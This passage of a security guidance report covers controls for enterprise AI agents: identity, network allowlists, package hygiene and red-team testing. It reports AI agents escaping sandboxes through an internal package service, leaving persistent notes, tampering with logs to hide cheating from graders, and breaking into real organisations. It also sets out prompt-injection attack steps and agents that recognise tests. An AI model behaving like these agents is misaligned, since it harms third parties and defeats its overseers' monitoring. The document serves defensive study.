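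The controls make the logs more useful. If an agent that never needs to change contracts tries to change one, the request is refused, and the logged refusal is a clear warning to anyone who reads it. Without the controls, the same request would succeed and look routine.

### Checking the person behind the request

The standard remedy for a confused deputy, such as the agent that deleted the firewall logs, is to check the requester's permissions as well as the agent's. If a clerk who may approve invoices up to $100 asks the procurement agent to approve one for $180, the policy service should refuse, even though the agent's own limit is $200.

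This works less well for agents that start without an employee's request. If a supplier's email triggers the procurement agent and the service applies the supplier's permissions, the agent can do nothing in the finance system because the supplier has no permissions there, but applying only the agent's permissions removes the protection. A deployer can get around this by having a named manager delegate a narrow task in advance, such as approving invoices against existing orders, and treating each run as part of that delegation. The manager's permissions then limit what the agent can do, and someone is accountable for the result.

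### The Binance theft

A theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026 involved the company's own AI tool. Binance's 30 October *Security Incident Update* put the impact at about $6.3 billion. Its early findings pointed to the laptop of an engineer who helped run the company's systems. An attacker used the laptop to reach a service container (a self-contained package in which a program runs) and submitted unauthorised withdrawals. Binance found no evidence that any of its wallets' private keys had leaked.

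Binance gave more detail in early November. According to Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026), an engineer had downloaded a malicious technical test during a fake recruitment process. The attackers then moved between developers' devices until they reached a service that authorises wallet transactions. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) adds that a tampered developer download and internal AI tools helped them reach the wallet engineers' devices. This is the company's preliminary account, and Makhana Mornings cautions that it does not establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft on its own.

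In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a cybersecurity expert said that Binance's own AI tools had become part of the attack. The reports show that AI tools helped the attackers move between devices, but not what those tools could read or change, or whose credentials they used. If a tool ran with only the first engineer's permissions, it may have saved the attackers time but gave them little access beyond what the laptop provided. If it had wider permissions, it was probably a confused deputy, and checking who was behind each request might have stopped the attackers earlier.

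In the final step, the attackers apparently didn't need to steal private keys, because they could submit withdrawals through a service that already had the authority to approve them. The procurement agent's approvals carry the same danger, whether or not AI was involved in this step at Binance. Binance later rebuilt systems and withdrew credentials connected with the affected engineers, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026).

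### NIST's project on agent identity

In February 2026, NCCoE, NIST's applied cybersecurity centre, published a concept paper that is mostly a list of questions about the controls above. Should an agent have a fixed identity, or a new one for each task? How should an organisation issue, update and cancel the agent's keys? How can an agent prove it is authorised to take an action, and how can the organisation trace that action back to a person's approval?

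One of the hardest questions is how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need. When the work varies from day to day, the minimum permissions become clear only afterwards. NCCoE also asks what happens when an agent combines data from several sources. For example, a clerk may have permission to see each supplier's delivery dates, but an agent's summary of all of them could reveal the launch date of a secret product.

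NCCoE proposes to build on existing standards and is considering six in particular:

| Standard | What it does | Possible use for the procurement agent |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Lets a program use a service within set limits, through tokens instead of a person's password | A token that allows it to read contracts |
| OpenID Connect | Passes on verified information about who has logged in | Showing which manager started a task |
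| SPIFFE, with its software SPIRE | Gives running programs cryptographic identities | Identifying the agent to the finance system |
| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes accounts across several systems | Removing all the agent's accounts when it retires |
| Next Generation Access Control | Decides on access from the attributes of users and data, and can update its rules after an event | Withdrawing approval rights when the task ends |
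| Model Context Protocol | Connects models to tools and data, and relies on OAuth for permissions | Connecting the agent to the currency converter |

The project would cover agents that help with office work, security or software development inside an enterprise. It leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, at least at first. This makes the work manageable, but the project would not cover a supplier's agent that negotiates with the enterprise's procurement agent.

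The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a November conference session. The listing still described the demonstration project as "planned", and the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, gives its status as "Soliciting Comments". NCCoE has published a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback on a rolling basis. It has also published two blog posts, the August one on bad habits and Booth's October one on design principles.

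NCCoE plans to publish a practice guide with example systems built in its laboratories from commercial products. Ten months after the concept paper, deployers have no such example to copy. They can still start using narrow, short-lived credentials, because NIST says the technology already exists.

### Where practitioners find the tools wanting

Companies that responded to NIST's January request largely agree on the goal. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Cloudflare, Ericsson and others as favouring unique credentials for each agent, narrow authorisation and revocation at machine speed. It also finds a consensus that NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines, SP 800-63, are the right foundation but do not fully cover agents. Several of these companies sell identity services, so their agreement is unsurprising, but practitioners describe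 fairly specific difficulties.

The most basic problem is that organisations don't know which agents they have. TechInformed reported on an April 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey in which a large majority of enterprises had found unknown agents in their systems. Token Security commissioned the survey and benefits from that finding, because it sells tools for managing the identities of software and agents. The problem is still plausible, and a registry solves only part of it. Systems can refuse an unlisted agent that presents its own key, but an agent that uses an employee's login looks like the employee. To find agents that use employee logins, an organisation has to search computers and software subscriptions, and ask staff without threatening to punish them.

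Shared credentials persist because they are convenient. NIST concludes that for consumers the secure option will also have to be the easy one. A commenter on its post, whose company sells an alternative, made the same argument about enterprises, saying these habits began as the fastest way to get an agent working. A deployer can make a new agent identity quicker to get than a colleague's password, because people will avoid an official process that takes two weeks.

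Delegation gets harder with each additional agent because access tokens don't cleanly record the chain of delegation. NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* explains that OAuth can represent one party acting for another but does not fully cover longer chains. If one of the agents belongs to another company, the deployer's registry and policy service have no authority over it, and the two companies have to agree on whose records to trust.

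Standards bodies are working on agent identity and delegation but have not yet agreed on one approach. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026), a guide to the proposals, describes two independent ones, both called AAuth. Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's would extend OAuth, while Dick Hardt's has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation. Work on a third proposal, the AI Identity Management System, is under way at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. A deployer that commits to one of these now may have to replace it. Until the standards settle, it would be prudent to keep delegation chains short and end them at the organisation's boundary, where an agent would make an ordinary request under its own company's account.

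Many products also can't express permission for a single task. An API key often opens everything a service offers. OAuth tokens carry "scopes", but a service may define these broadly, with one scope for approving invoices and no way to add limits such as "up to $200, from this supplier, until five o'clock". The OpenID Foundation (2026) describes a mismatch between agents that need fine-grained decisions from access systems and the less mature systems that organisations have installed. Two extensions can help, but only if the finance system's vendor supports them. Rich Authorization Requests let a program specify the details of the action it is requesting, and AuthZEN gives products a common way to consult an outside policy service.

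If the vendor offers only a broad credential, the deployer can put a small program of its own between the agent and the finance system. The program holds the credential, accepts only requests to approve an invoice, checks the amount, supplier and time, and passes on the requests that qualify. Because the agent never has the credential, neither a planted instruction nor a compromised converter can make the agent reveal it. But the program itself has wide permissions, so the deployer has to keep it simple enough for an engineer to check every line, and it must not use a language model.

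## Restricting what the agent can reach on the network

The small program in front of the finance system limits what the procurement agent can do there, but it doesn't restrict the agent's other connections. The agent needs no credential to open a public web page, so an attacker could still collect a competitor's price by getting it to load an address that contains the price. Network restrictions determine which connections the agent's machine can make, whatever the model outputs.

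The Key Practices, from NIST, NSA and CISA, includes these restrictions among ten technical practices, numbered 1.1 to 1.10. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors make three short recommendations on isolation and give related advice elsewhere in their guidance. Neither group provides sample firewall rules or an order for carrying out the work. It makes sense to remove unnecessary connections first, then control the rest.

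### Deciding whether the agent needs the internet

Practice 1.1 limits an agent's access to only the information, systems and tools its task requires. To apply this to the network, the deployer can list every system the task involves and ask how the agent could reach each one without open internet access.

The procurement agent uses a mailbox, a contract repository and a finance system, all at fixed addresses that the organisation knows. The currency converter would not need internet access if a separate program downloaded the day's exchange rates each morning and saved them in a file for the agent to read. A person can open links in suppliers' emails instead of the agent.

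Most deployments will still have one outside connection, because the vendor usually hosts the model. The agent's software sends the vendor every email and contract the agent works on. The mailbox also receives text from strangers, so an agent with "no internet access" in the usual sense can still receive a planted instruction.

### Allowed destinations and the monitored gateway

Practice 1.5 pairs the strict allowlist with a monitored gateway for any network access the agent requires. A gateway is a server between the agent's machine and the rest of the network. The agent's machine can connect only to the gateway, which checks each requested destination against the list, records the request, and forwards or refuses it. If the traffic is encrypted, the gateway may be able to read only the destination. To distinguish a request to read a contract from a request to delete one, it has to decrypt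 the request or pass it to a program that can.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that agents may gain unintended access where allowlists are "incomplete or outdated". An outdated list can still permit connections to a supplier's web address after the supplier has closed and somebody else has registered the address. An incomplete list is dangerous when it covers some kinds of access and leaves others open, for example by listing websites but not the commands that the agent may run. Otherwise, it should only block too much.

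The same agencies say that outgoing network traffic may need human approval. An agent can make hundreds of connections, too many for a person to approve one by one, so it is more practical for a person to approve each addition to the list of allowed destinations.

A rule set for the procurement agent, invented for illustration, might look like this:

1. The agent's machine may connect to the gateway and to nothing else, including other machines in the same office.
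2. The gateway forwards requests to the model vendor and attaches the company's own key to each one.
3. It forwards requests to read contracts and refuses requests to change or delete them.
4. It forwards requests to the small program in front of the finance system, which looks up purchase records and approves invoices within the agent's limits.
5. It lets the agent read the procurement mailbox and save draft replies, but not send them.
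6. It lets the agent read the daily file of exchange rates.
7. It refuses every other destination, including any to which a permitted site redirects the agent.
8. It logs every request on a server that the agent cannot reach. After five refusals in an hour, it disconnects the agent and alerts the security team.

The last rule also follows practices 1.6 and 1.7, in which NIST, NSA and CISA ask for a policy for responding to defined scenarios, automatic enforcement of it, and a way to stop an agent quickly. Closing the gateway stops all the agent's connections at once but doesn't reverse an approval the finance system has already accepted.

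| What the agent tries | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open a supplier's link with a competitor's price in the address | Blocked | The site is not on the list. |
| Download a program that a phishing email recommends | Blocked | The site is not on the list. |
| Connect to the personnel database on the company's own network | Blocked | The agent's machine can reach only the gateway. |
| Read an email that contains a planted instruction | Allowed | The mailbox is a permitted source. |
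| Put a confidential price in a draft reply | Allowed | The agent may save drafts, so the person who sends them has to notice. |
| Send a whole contract to the model vendor | Allowed | The agent cannot work without the model. |

An allowlist restricts where text comes from but doesn't check what it contains. If the list includes a reputable supplier's website, the agent can still read anything a customer posts in the reviews there. Data can also leave through permitted services. If the list includes a popular file-sharing service, an attacker can open an account there to receive the data, and the gateway will detect only a connection to an approved company. Rule 2 reduces this risk on connections to the model vendor, because the gateway supplies the key and the agent can't substitute someone else's.

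Limiting how much data the agent can send helps against bulk theft, but small secrets can still get out. If the gateway lets the agent send 5 megabytes an hour, a list of 200 prices at 50 characters a line would take up about 10 kilobytes, or one five-hundredth of that allowance.

### Separating agents from each other and from production

Segmentation divides a network into parts and controls the traffic between them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend segmentation to limit the damage when an agent fails, and recommend placing high-risk agents in separate domains.

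The guidance illustrates weak segmentation with the customer support agent whose permissions the organisation checks only at start-up. The agent sorts support tickets and uses a scheduling component from another company. An attacker compromises the component and reaches customers' accounts. Because nothing separates this agent from those that handle billing and refunds, the attacker moves on to them, gaining more data and a way to manipulate money.

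If the organisation had placed each agent in its own segment, the compromised component could not have connected to the billing agent. The attacker could still have misused customers' accounts through the ticket agent, because that failure comes from the old permission checks. If the ticket agent sometimes has to request a refund, the organisation would need to leave an opening between the segments. It could restrict the opening to a form with a customer number, an order number and an amount, because a free-text field would let the attacker send instructions to the billing agent. The billing agent would still have to check each order, since the attacker could fill in the form too.

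In practice 1.2, NIST, NSA and CISA similarly recommend limiting communication between agents to intended channels. The deployer can also keep an agent away from the production systems that daily business depends on. For example, the procurement agent could read a copy of the contract repository that another program refreshes overnight. Nothing the agent did could then damage the originals. A contract signed in the morning would be missing from the copy until the next day, but that is tolerable for most invoices.

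### Disposable machines, leftovers and logs

Practice 1.2 also recommends single-use infrastructure where possible. The deployer starts each task on a fresh virtual machine (a simulated computer) built from a clean template and deletes it afterwards, so a malicious file from Monday's invoice is gone before Tuesday's is processed. For 150 invoices a month, this adds little delay even if each machine takes a minute to start. Deleting the machine also destroys evidence, so the deployer first has to copy out whatever an investigator might need.

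Giving the agent a clean machine doesn't help if it can leave something elsewhere and find it again. NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations, in practice 1.4, to map and restrict such "persistence mechanisms", along with unauthorised communication inside and outside the organisation. For the procurement agent, the map would include its memory, the drafts folder, mailbox rules, calendar entries, shared folders and any account it can create. The deployer might empty the drafts folder every night and have a person review anything the agent adds to its long-term memory.

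The agencies are particularly concerned about copying of the model's weights and about models running unmonitored. A deployer that rents its model does not hold the weights, but its agent might use another account to start a second session that the gateway does not monitor. The list of permitted destinations should therefore exclude other AI services.

OpenAI's experience shows why the map has to cover shared services. According to the company's technical report on its summer incident, its test agents worked in separate containers created for each run, but they left notes for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages. All the agents could use the service, and it remained after each container was gone. OpenAI erased the notes when it rebuilt the service in early July, but within days the agents found another way to leave notes there.

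Organisations also need to protect logs from the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend isolating agents in enclaves with no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. In practice, the gateway and the agent's scaffolding write the logs, and the agent's own account can't alter them. OpenAI reports that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from automated graders, but none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately used.

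### The escapes of summer 2026

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It disabled some safeguards so the results would reflect the models' full ability, and relied on a sandbox to keep the models off the internet. The agents still needed software packages, which OpenAI provided through an internal service so the agents wouldn't have to contact public sources directly. The network controls were meant to prevent uncontrolled outgoing traffic and connections to prohibited destinations, and to show which model took each action.

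The package service itself could reach the internet, and in July agents exploited previously unknown flaws in it to get online. OpenAI's outgoing network controls had blocked one agent's direct attempt to connect, but the permitted service provided a way around them. The agents looked on Hugging Face for solutions to their test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They also obtained credentials and limited internal data, and copied four private code repositories. The Record reported that Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models, datasets or software supply chain.

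OpenAI now prohibits high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, either directly or through another system. It has also added a second, independent layer of network isolation, so that compromising one service is not enough to reach the internet. A deployer can similarly check what each system on its allowlist can reach. The procurement agent's mail server, for instance, can reach anyone with an email address.

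Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company and an outside testing partner misunderstood each other about the set-up. The test machines had live internet access, so the models did not have to bypass any network restrictions to get online. Each model was told it was in a simulation with no internet connection. The models then broke into three real organisations. In one case, the model took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In another, the model published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure.

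In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. In July it had considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but after closer study it concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have revealed the mistake. Any deployer can do this by trying to reach an outside address from the agent's machine before the first task and after each change to the network.

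Johnson reported cases involving Google and Meta. The headlines of the linked news stories mention three hacked companies in the Google case, and an outside firm and a sandbox error in the Meta case.

Monitoring outgoing traffic helped in another case that summer. On 28 July, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, received an alert that data was leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found that it had submitted a malicious change to a public software project, and stopped the related tests. At OpenAI, the alert that led the company to the agents' July escape came 11 days after the escape.

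### Whether ordinary agents would do the same

The companies give good reasons to expect better behaviour in everyday use. The models had been told to hack something, had weakened safeguards, and worked for long periods on tasks that were sometimes impossible. Anthropic considers such misbehaviour unlikely when nobody has told the model to conduct a cyberattack. OpenAI repeated its test with the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT, and found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. UK AISI, which doesn't sell models, also says that its test conditions do not reflect how the public uses them.

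A hundredfold reduction may still leave many incidents. If an agent broke into something in one of every 50 test runs (an invented rate), the improved rate would be one in 5,000. If that rate also applied to ordinary tasks, an organisation running 200 a day would average one break-in every 25 days. Ordinary tasks aren't hacking exercises, so the real rate should be much lower, but a deployer can't work out how much lower from OpenAI's figure.

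One of OpenAI's earlier findings is more worrying for deployers because it involved ordinary office work. In May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files it could not reach because it had no internet access. OpenAI reports that the agent tried to compromise the package service to get the files, but failed. A procurement agent that can't open a supplier's attachment is in a similar position, although OpenAI's agent was a model in training, not a finished product.

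The barrier failures apply more directly to ordinary companies than the models' behaviour does. Ordinary companies also misunderstand their contractors, leave connections open and trust internal services that can reach the internet. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, McKerchar describes OpenAI's case as more about containment than about an attacker, and argues that decades-old security fundamentals still decide the outcome. Sophos sells products that provide some of those fundamentals, but the accounts from the companies involved support this view. A deployer has reason to fix its network even if it expects its agent to behave well.

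### Software packages and tools that agents download

Like human programmers, agents that write software install packages, which are bundles of ready-made code, from public registries where almost anyone can publish. Other agents may add tools or load packages while they work. This code then runs inside the organisation's network.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn of "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a malicious tool or agent under a legitimate name or a similar one. They advise deployers to restrict agents to approved tools and versions, check regularly that these are secure, and keep a registry of components from other companies. They also recommend getting a software bill of materials, a list of a product's components, when buying an agent. The deployer can use this list to find out quickly whether its agent contains a package that has turned out to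 be malicious.

Choosing trustworthy tools is not easy. SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* cites an early 2026 census of 17,468 servers offering tools through the Model Context Protocol, of which only 12.9% scored "high trust". A low score doesn't make a server malicious, but someone has to check the server before connecting an agent to it.

Mario Vuksan of ReversingLabs makes the strongest claim for this risk in a CyberScoop opinion piece, *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026). Vuksan writes that nearly all the year's agent incidents "ran through the software supply chain". ReversingLabs sells software package inspection and is a partner in the Nvidia safety platform that the piece discusses, so it would gain if readers agreed. The claim is also too broad. OpenAI's agents did escape through a package service, but only one of Anthropic's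 four incidents, by the company's account, involved a package.

Vuksan is right on the narrower point that a rule can allow an agent to install a package but can't establish that the package matches its description. ReversingLabs found a case in which a coding agent added a malicious package to a cryptocurrency project. The attackers, whom the company links to North Korea, had written the package's documentation to persuade AI assistants more than human programmers. An allowlist that permits the whole registry would have let the package through.

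Johnson (2026) reports in *Researchers say OpenAI agents were behind May hacking campaign targeting RubyGems* that OpenAI confirmed its agents were behind a flood of packages on the RubyGems registry in May. According to Vuksan, OpenAI says the agents were doing benign tasks, but RubyGems removed more than 500 of the packages as malicious. An agent that only needs to install packages should not be able to publish them.

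Many packages include scripts that run during installation, often with all the permissions of the user who installs them. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package Security Defenses for AI Agents*, recommends disabling these scripts by default, and observes that agents can tolerate the resulting inconvenience better than people can. Another inexpensive defence is a waiting period before installing new packages, which gives others time to discover any that are malicious.

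A waiting period for newly published packages works only if the installation program enforces it. *Unfinished Work in Package Security* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes a software project, Nx, that had configured a seven-day wait. In May 2026 a contributor installed a malicious package that was 77 minutes old, because the project's installation program predated the setting and skipped the check. Credentials stolen through the package contributed to a malicious release of one of the project's own products a week later. A deployer can test the rule by trying to install a harmless package, published that day, on the agent's machine and confirming that the installation is blocked.

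The procurement agent has no reason to install anything while it works. Its developers can choose and inspect the packages in advance and build them into the template for the disposable machines, so the allowlist doesn't need to include a package registry. A coding agent needs a wider choice of packages, which its deployer could offer through an internal store of approved ones. A separate process should fill the store, so that the server the agent uses has no internet connection.

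### The cost of a strict allowlist

Nobody can list in advance every site an agent might need. For example, an agent looking for a cheaper supplier is not much use if it can visit only the suppliers the company already knows. OpenAI faced this problem in its own tests and allowed some access to packages and web pages because the work required it. It describes the result as a balance between security and utility.

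Matt Hartman, a former senior CISA official, accepts that controls on agents will "inevitably involve trade-offs in capability and speed", but calls this a familiar challenge in cybersecurity (interviewed in Johnson, 2026, *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*). The Careful Adoption guidance is firmer, advising organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature.

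For many tasks the loss is small. Suppose 10 of the procurement agent's 150 invoices a month include a link that matters, and a clerk needs three minutes to open each one and copy out the details. That adds half an hour of work a month, compared with the ten hours the agent saves. The deployer can also check the gateway's log for blocked sites that the agent keeps requesting, and allow those that prove necessary.

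Where the work does require the open web, the deployer can divide it between two agents. One searches for suppliers but has no access to contracts or email, so a hostile page can't make it leak them. The other can read the contracts but can't reach the web. The first agent passes its findings to the second as a table of names, products and prices, with no other free text. A false price can still get through, but the table leaves far less room for a planted instruction.

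Another compromise is to let the agent read only saved copies of web pages. The agent's requests then never reach the site's owner, so it can't leak a secret by putting it in a page's address. OpenAI still gives some restricted workloads a cached form of internet access. The copies may be out of date, and they can still contain planted instructions.

Neither arrangement suits an agent that must combine confidential material with what it finds online. An agent investigating a takeover target, for example, might choose each search based on the last private document it read, and the search terms alone could reveal the deal. The deployer then has to accept that risk, have a person approve each search, or do the work without an agent.

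## Testing the agent, monitoring it and requiring human approval

Permissions and network rules limit the damage that a misled agent can do, but they don't prevent all of it. The procurement agent, which may approve matching invoices of up to $200, can still approve a fraudulent one for $190. Before the agent starts work, the deployer can test how easily somebody could mislead it. Once it is working, staff can monitor it and hold some of its actions until a person approves them.

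### What the agencies ask testers to do

The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors put most of their advice on testing in a chapter for developers and vendors. A deployer can ask the vendor for test results, but the vendor hasn't tested the agent with the deployer's contracts, tools and permissions, so the deployer has to do some testing too.

The agencies' testing advice starts with a threat model, which describes who might attack the system, what they want and how they might get it. Testers turn this into scenarios, including unusual ones, and run each under different conditions, for example by changing the tools, the model or the agent's degree of autonomy, or by adding other agents. Because a model's output is partly random, the agencies also suggest collecting several responses to the same prompt. They recommend red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and testing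 agents in a sandbox before deploying them.

For the procurement agent, a tester might hide an instruction in an invoice's notes field, or pose as a clerk and ask for an approval that the clerk has no authority to request. Ten such scenarios, each run 25 times with and without web access and at two levels of autonomy, come to 1,000 runs. This is manageable because a program can check a test copy of the finance system after each run to see what the agent changed. That check is more reliable than the agent's own account.

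The agencies write that gaps in current methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. The tests they recommend can still reveal problems, such as an agent that pays a fraudster. But if the agent doesn't pay, the deployer learns only that one attack failed under one set of conditions.

### The hijacking tests of January 2025

In January 2025, NIST's AI centre, CAISI, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes experiments on agent hijacking, the centre's term for prompt injection. CAISI staff used AgentDojo, a testing framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack messaging account and a bank. In each scenario, the agent receives a legitimate task and comes across text containing instructions to do something harmful. The attack succeeds if the agent follows those instructions.

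The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models that best resisted these attacks. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. The staff and colleagues from UK AISI then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the office tasks and testing them on others. Their strongest new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also succeeded in the other three environments, though nobody had designed them for those.

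The staff also tried five harmful tasks repeatedly. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have passed 90% after three attempts. The slower rise suggests that the agent almost always resisted some attacks, while others would eventually succeed if repeated.

CAISI therefore suggests looking at the result for each task as well as the average. One task with a high success rate was to download and run a malicious script, which can enable many other attacks. A deployer that saw only the 57% average would not know whether the successful attacks involved harmless emails or malicious scripts.

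### Prompt injection in 2026

Newer models resist known attacks much better, but none resists all of them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with support from government institutes and AI developers. The 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000 and made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In one example, a fake marketing email contained instructions for an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit that message from its summary.

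About 3% of the attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and every model failed at least once. Unlike most real attackers, the contestants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn, not as an estimate of how often real attacks work.

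But an attack success rate per attempt can also make an agent look safer than it is, because attackers can try repeatedly. A fraudster can send 64 invoices for almost nothing, and if each has an independent 3% chance of success, there is an 86% chance that at least one will succeed.

The competition is more useful for comparing models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that the models differed sharply in robustness, and that the more capable ones were not uniformly more secure. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but rarely the other way round. A deployer that can choose between models should therefore ask how well each one resists hijacking, since a high score for general ability doesn't measure that.

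In October, *BrowseSafe++* (2026) found a larger gap when it compared fixed attacks with attacks that adapt. The researchers tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks. They began each task with an existing injection and, if it failed, revised it in response to what the agent did, for up to 64 attempts. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the attacks succeeded against four of the agents. The last two columns divide the adapted attacks into those that only had to change the agent's answer and those that had to make the agent change something in an application.

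| Model | Original injection | After adapting | Change the answer | Change something in an application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1 | 30.7 | 40.6 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5 | 65.2 | 81.4 | 28.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9 | 92.9 | 96.9 | 83.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6 | 95.4 | 97.0 | 91.4 |

Kimi K2 resisted the original, fixed injections better than Claude Sonnet 5 did, but after the injections were adapted, it was the easiest of the seven models to hijack and Sonnet 5 was the hardest. A buyer who looked only at the fixed test would therefore have preferred the more vulnerable model.

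The difference between the last two columns matters for human approval. Even if the procurement agent only makes recommendations, an attacker can exploit it without having it change any records. If the attacker gets the agent to report that a false invoice matches its contract, a clerk who trusts the recommendation will approve it.

### Why a good score on a fixed test says little

A fixed test contains known attacks. Developers can train their models to resist those attacks, which improves the scores. A real attacker who fails changes the wording, where the attack is hidden or the whole approach, and no test can include every variation.

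*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes tests of Auto Mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, that replaces the agent's questions to its user with an automatic safety check. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test the setting against prompt injection. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then tried an attack of his own design, which succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of runs.

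Rehberger's attack contained no harmful instruction. He disguised a website as a collection of notebook records, and the agent went there because its user had asked for a summary of a page. The attack then went as follows:

1. The website refused the agent's normal request, so the agent tried again with a command-line tool and received a compressed folder.
2. The agent unpacked the folder and sensibly declined to run the unknown program inside. It wrote a small script of its own instead.
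3. It ran the script from inside the unpacked folder, where Rehberger had left a file with the same name as a standard system component.
4. The script loaded Rehberger's file in place of the real component, and his code ran on the user's machine.

A filter that looks for malicious instructions would have found none. The zero score may have been accurate for the 72 scenarios, but it was weaker evidence than it looked. Running one scenario ten times doesn't test ten different attacks, so 72 is the fairer number of trials. Zero successes in 72 trials is still consistent with a true success rate of about 4%, assuming future attacks resemble the tested ones.

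An adaptive test finds only the weaknesses its attacker can exploit. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that a group of AI agents, searching together and sharing notes, found injections that still worked against frontier models. In the same study, Siren, which the paper describes as the only reproducible open-source adaptive attacker, rarely succeeded even against older models. A deployer that ran Siren would probably conclude that its agent was secure.

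According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan tested the Beam model with Shade, a commercial automated attacker that injects text into recorded agent sessions. The report advises caution in comparing Shade's scores across models because Shade had learned its techniques against Claude models. A low score may mean that a model is robust or only that it differs from Claude.

The number of attacks in a test is also a poor guide to an agent's security. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack, and that a larger collection may just repeat the same attack. When a vendor says that its agent has withstood 10,000 attacks, the deployer should ask how many different kinds there were and whether the attackers could adapt.

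Defences also work less well in conditions they weren't designed for. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models on more than 41,000 attacked tasks. Filters built to detect unsafe chatbot conversations did poorly against instructions planted in an agent's surroundings. The most effective single measure was adding firm instructions to the agent's prompt, although its effect on ordinary work varied by model. The agents rarely refused an attack explicitly, so a deployer can't expect an agent to report the planted instructions it finds.

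### Agents that recognise a test

The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that agents may show a kind of "awareness" that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour to get good results. If the procurement agent treats invoices more suspiciously when they look artificial, it will perform better in tests than in real use.

Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI evaluation company Apollo Research, told a Senate subcommittee in September that the tools for detecting misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, are getting worse (Hobbhahn, 2026, *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*). Apollo offers a monitoring product, so it has some stake in this claim, but the six agencies have no such stake and give a similar warning.

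Recognising a test can also make an agent behave worse. An agent may take risks because it believes it is in a simulation where nothing is real, as Anthropic's models apparently did in the summer. Deployers therefore can't correct for recognition by assuming that an agent always performs a little worse in real use than in tests.

A deployer can make tests harder for the agent to recognise by building them from copies of its own past invoices, with realistic names and amounts, instead of using an invoice from "Test Supplier 1". It can then compare how the agent behaves in the tests and in its first few weeks of supervised work. If the agent queried one test invoice in ten but only one real invoice in a hundred, the deployer would have reason not to rely on the test, because either the test invoices were unrepresentative or the agent could tell them apart from real ones.

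### Testing the controls without the model

A deployer can get firmer answers by testing the controls around the model. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend in practice 1.9 that organisations red-team their controls with both people and AI systems before putting those controls into use. They add that AI systems should do this only where an action outside the test's limits could not harm critical systems, which is a sensible condition after a summer in which several tests went beyond their limits.

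The simplest test uses no AI. A tester sends requests with the procurement agent's own credentials, as if an attacker had hijacked the model completely. The tester tries to approve a $48,000 invoice, open a website that is not on the allowlist and alter a log. The tester also tries to approve eleven invoices of $190 in one day, which together exceed the $2,000 limit. The controls should stop all of these attempts. Clever wording doesn't affect these controls, and no model is involved that could detect the test and behave differently.

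This kind of test can't cover the single fraudulent $190 invoice, because the controls are meant to allow such a request. The deployer has to catch the fraud while the agent is working.

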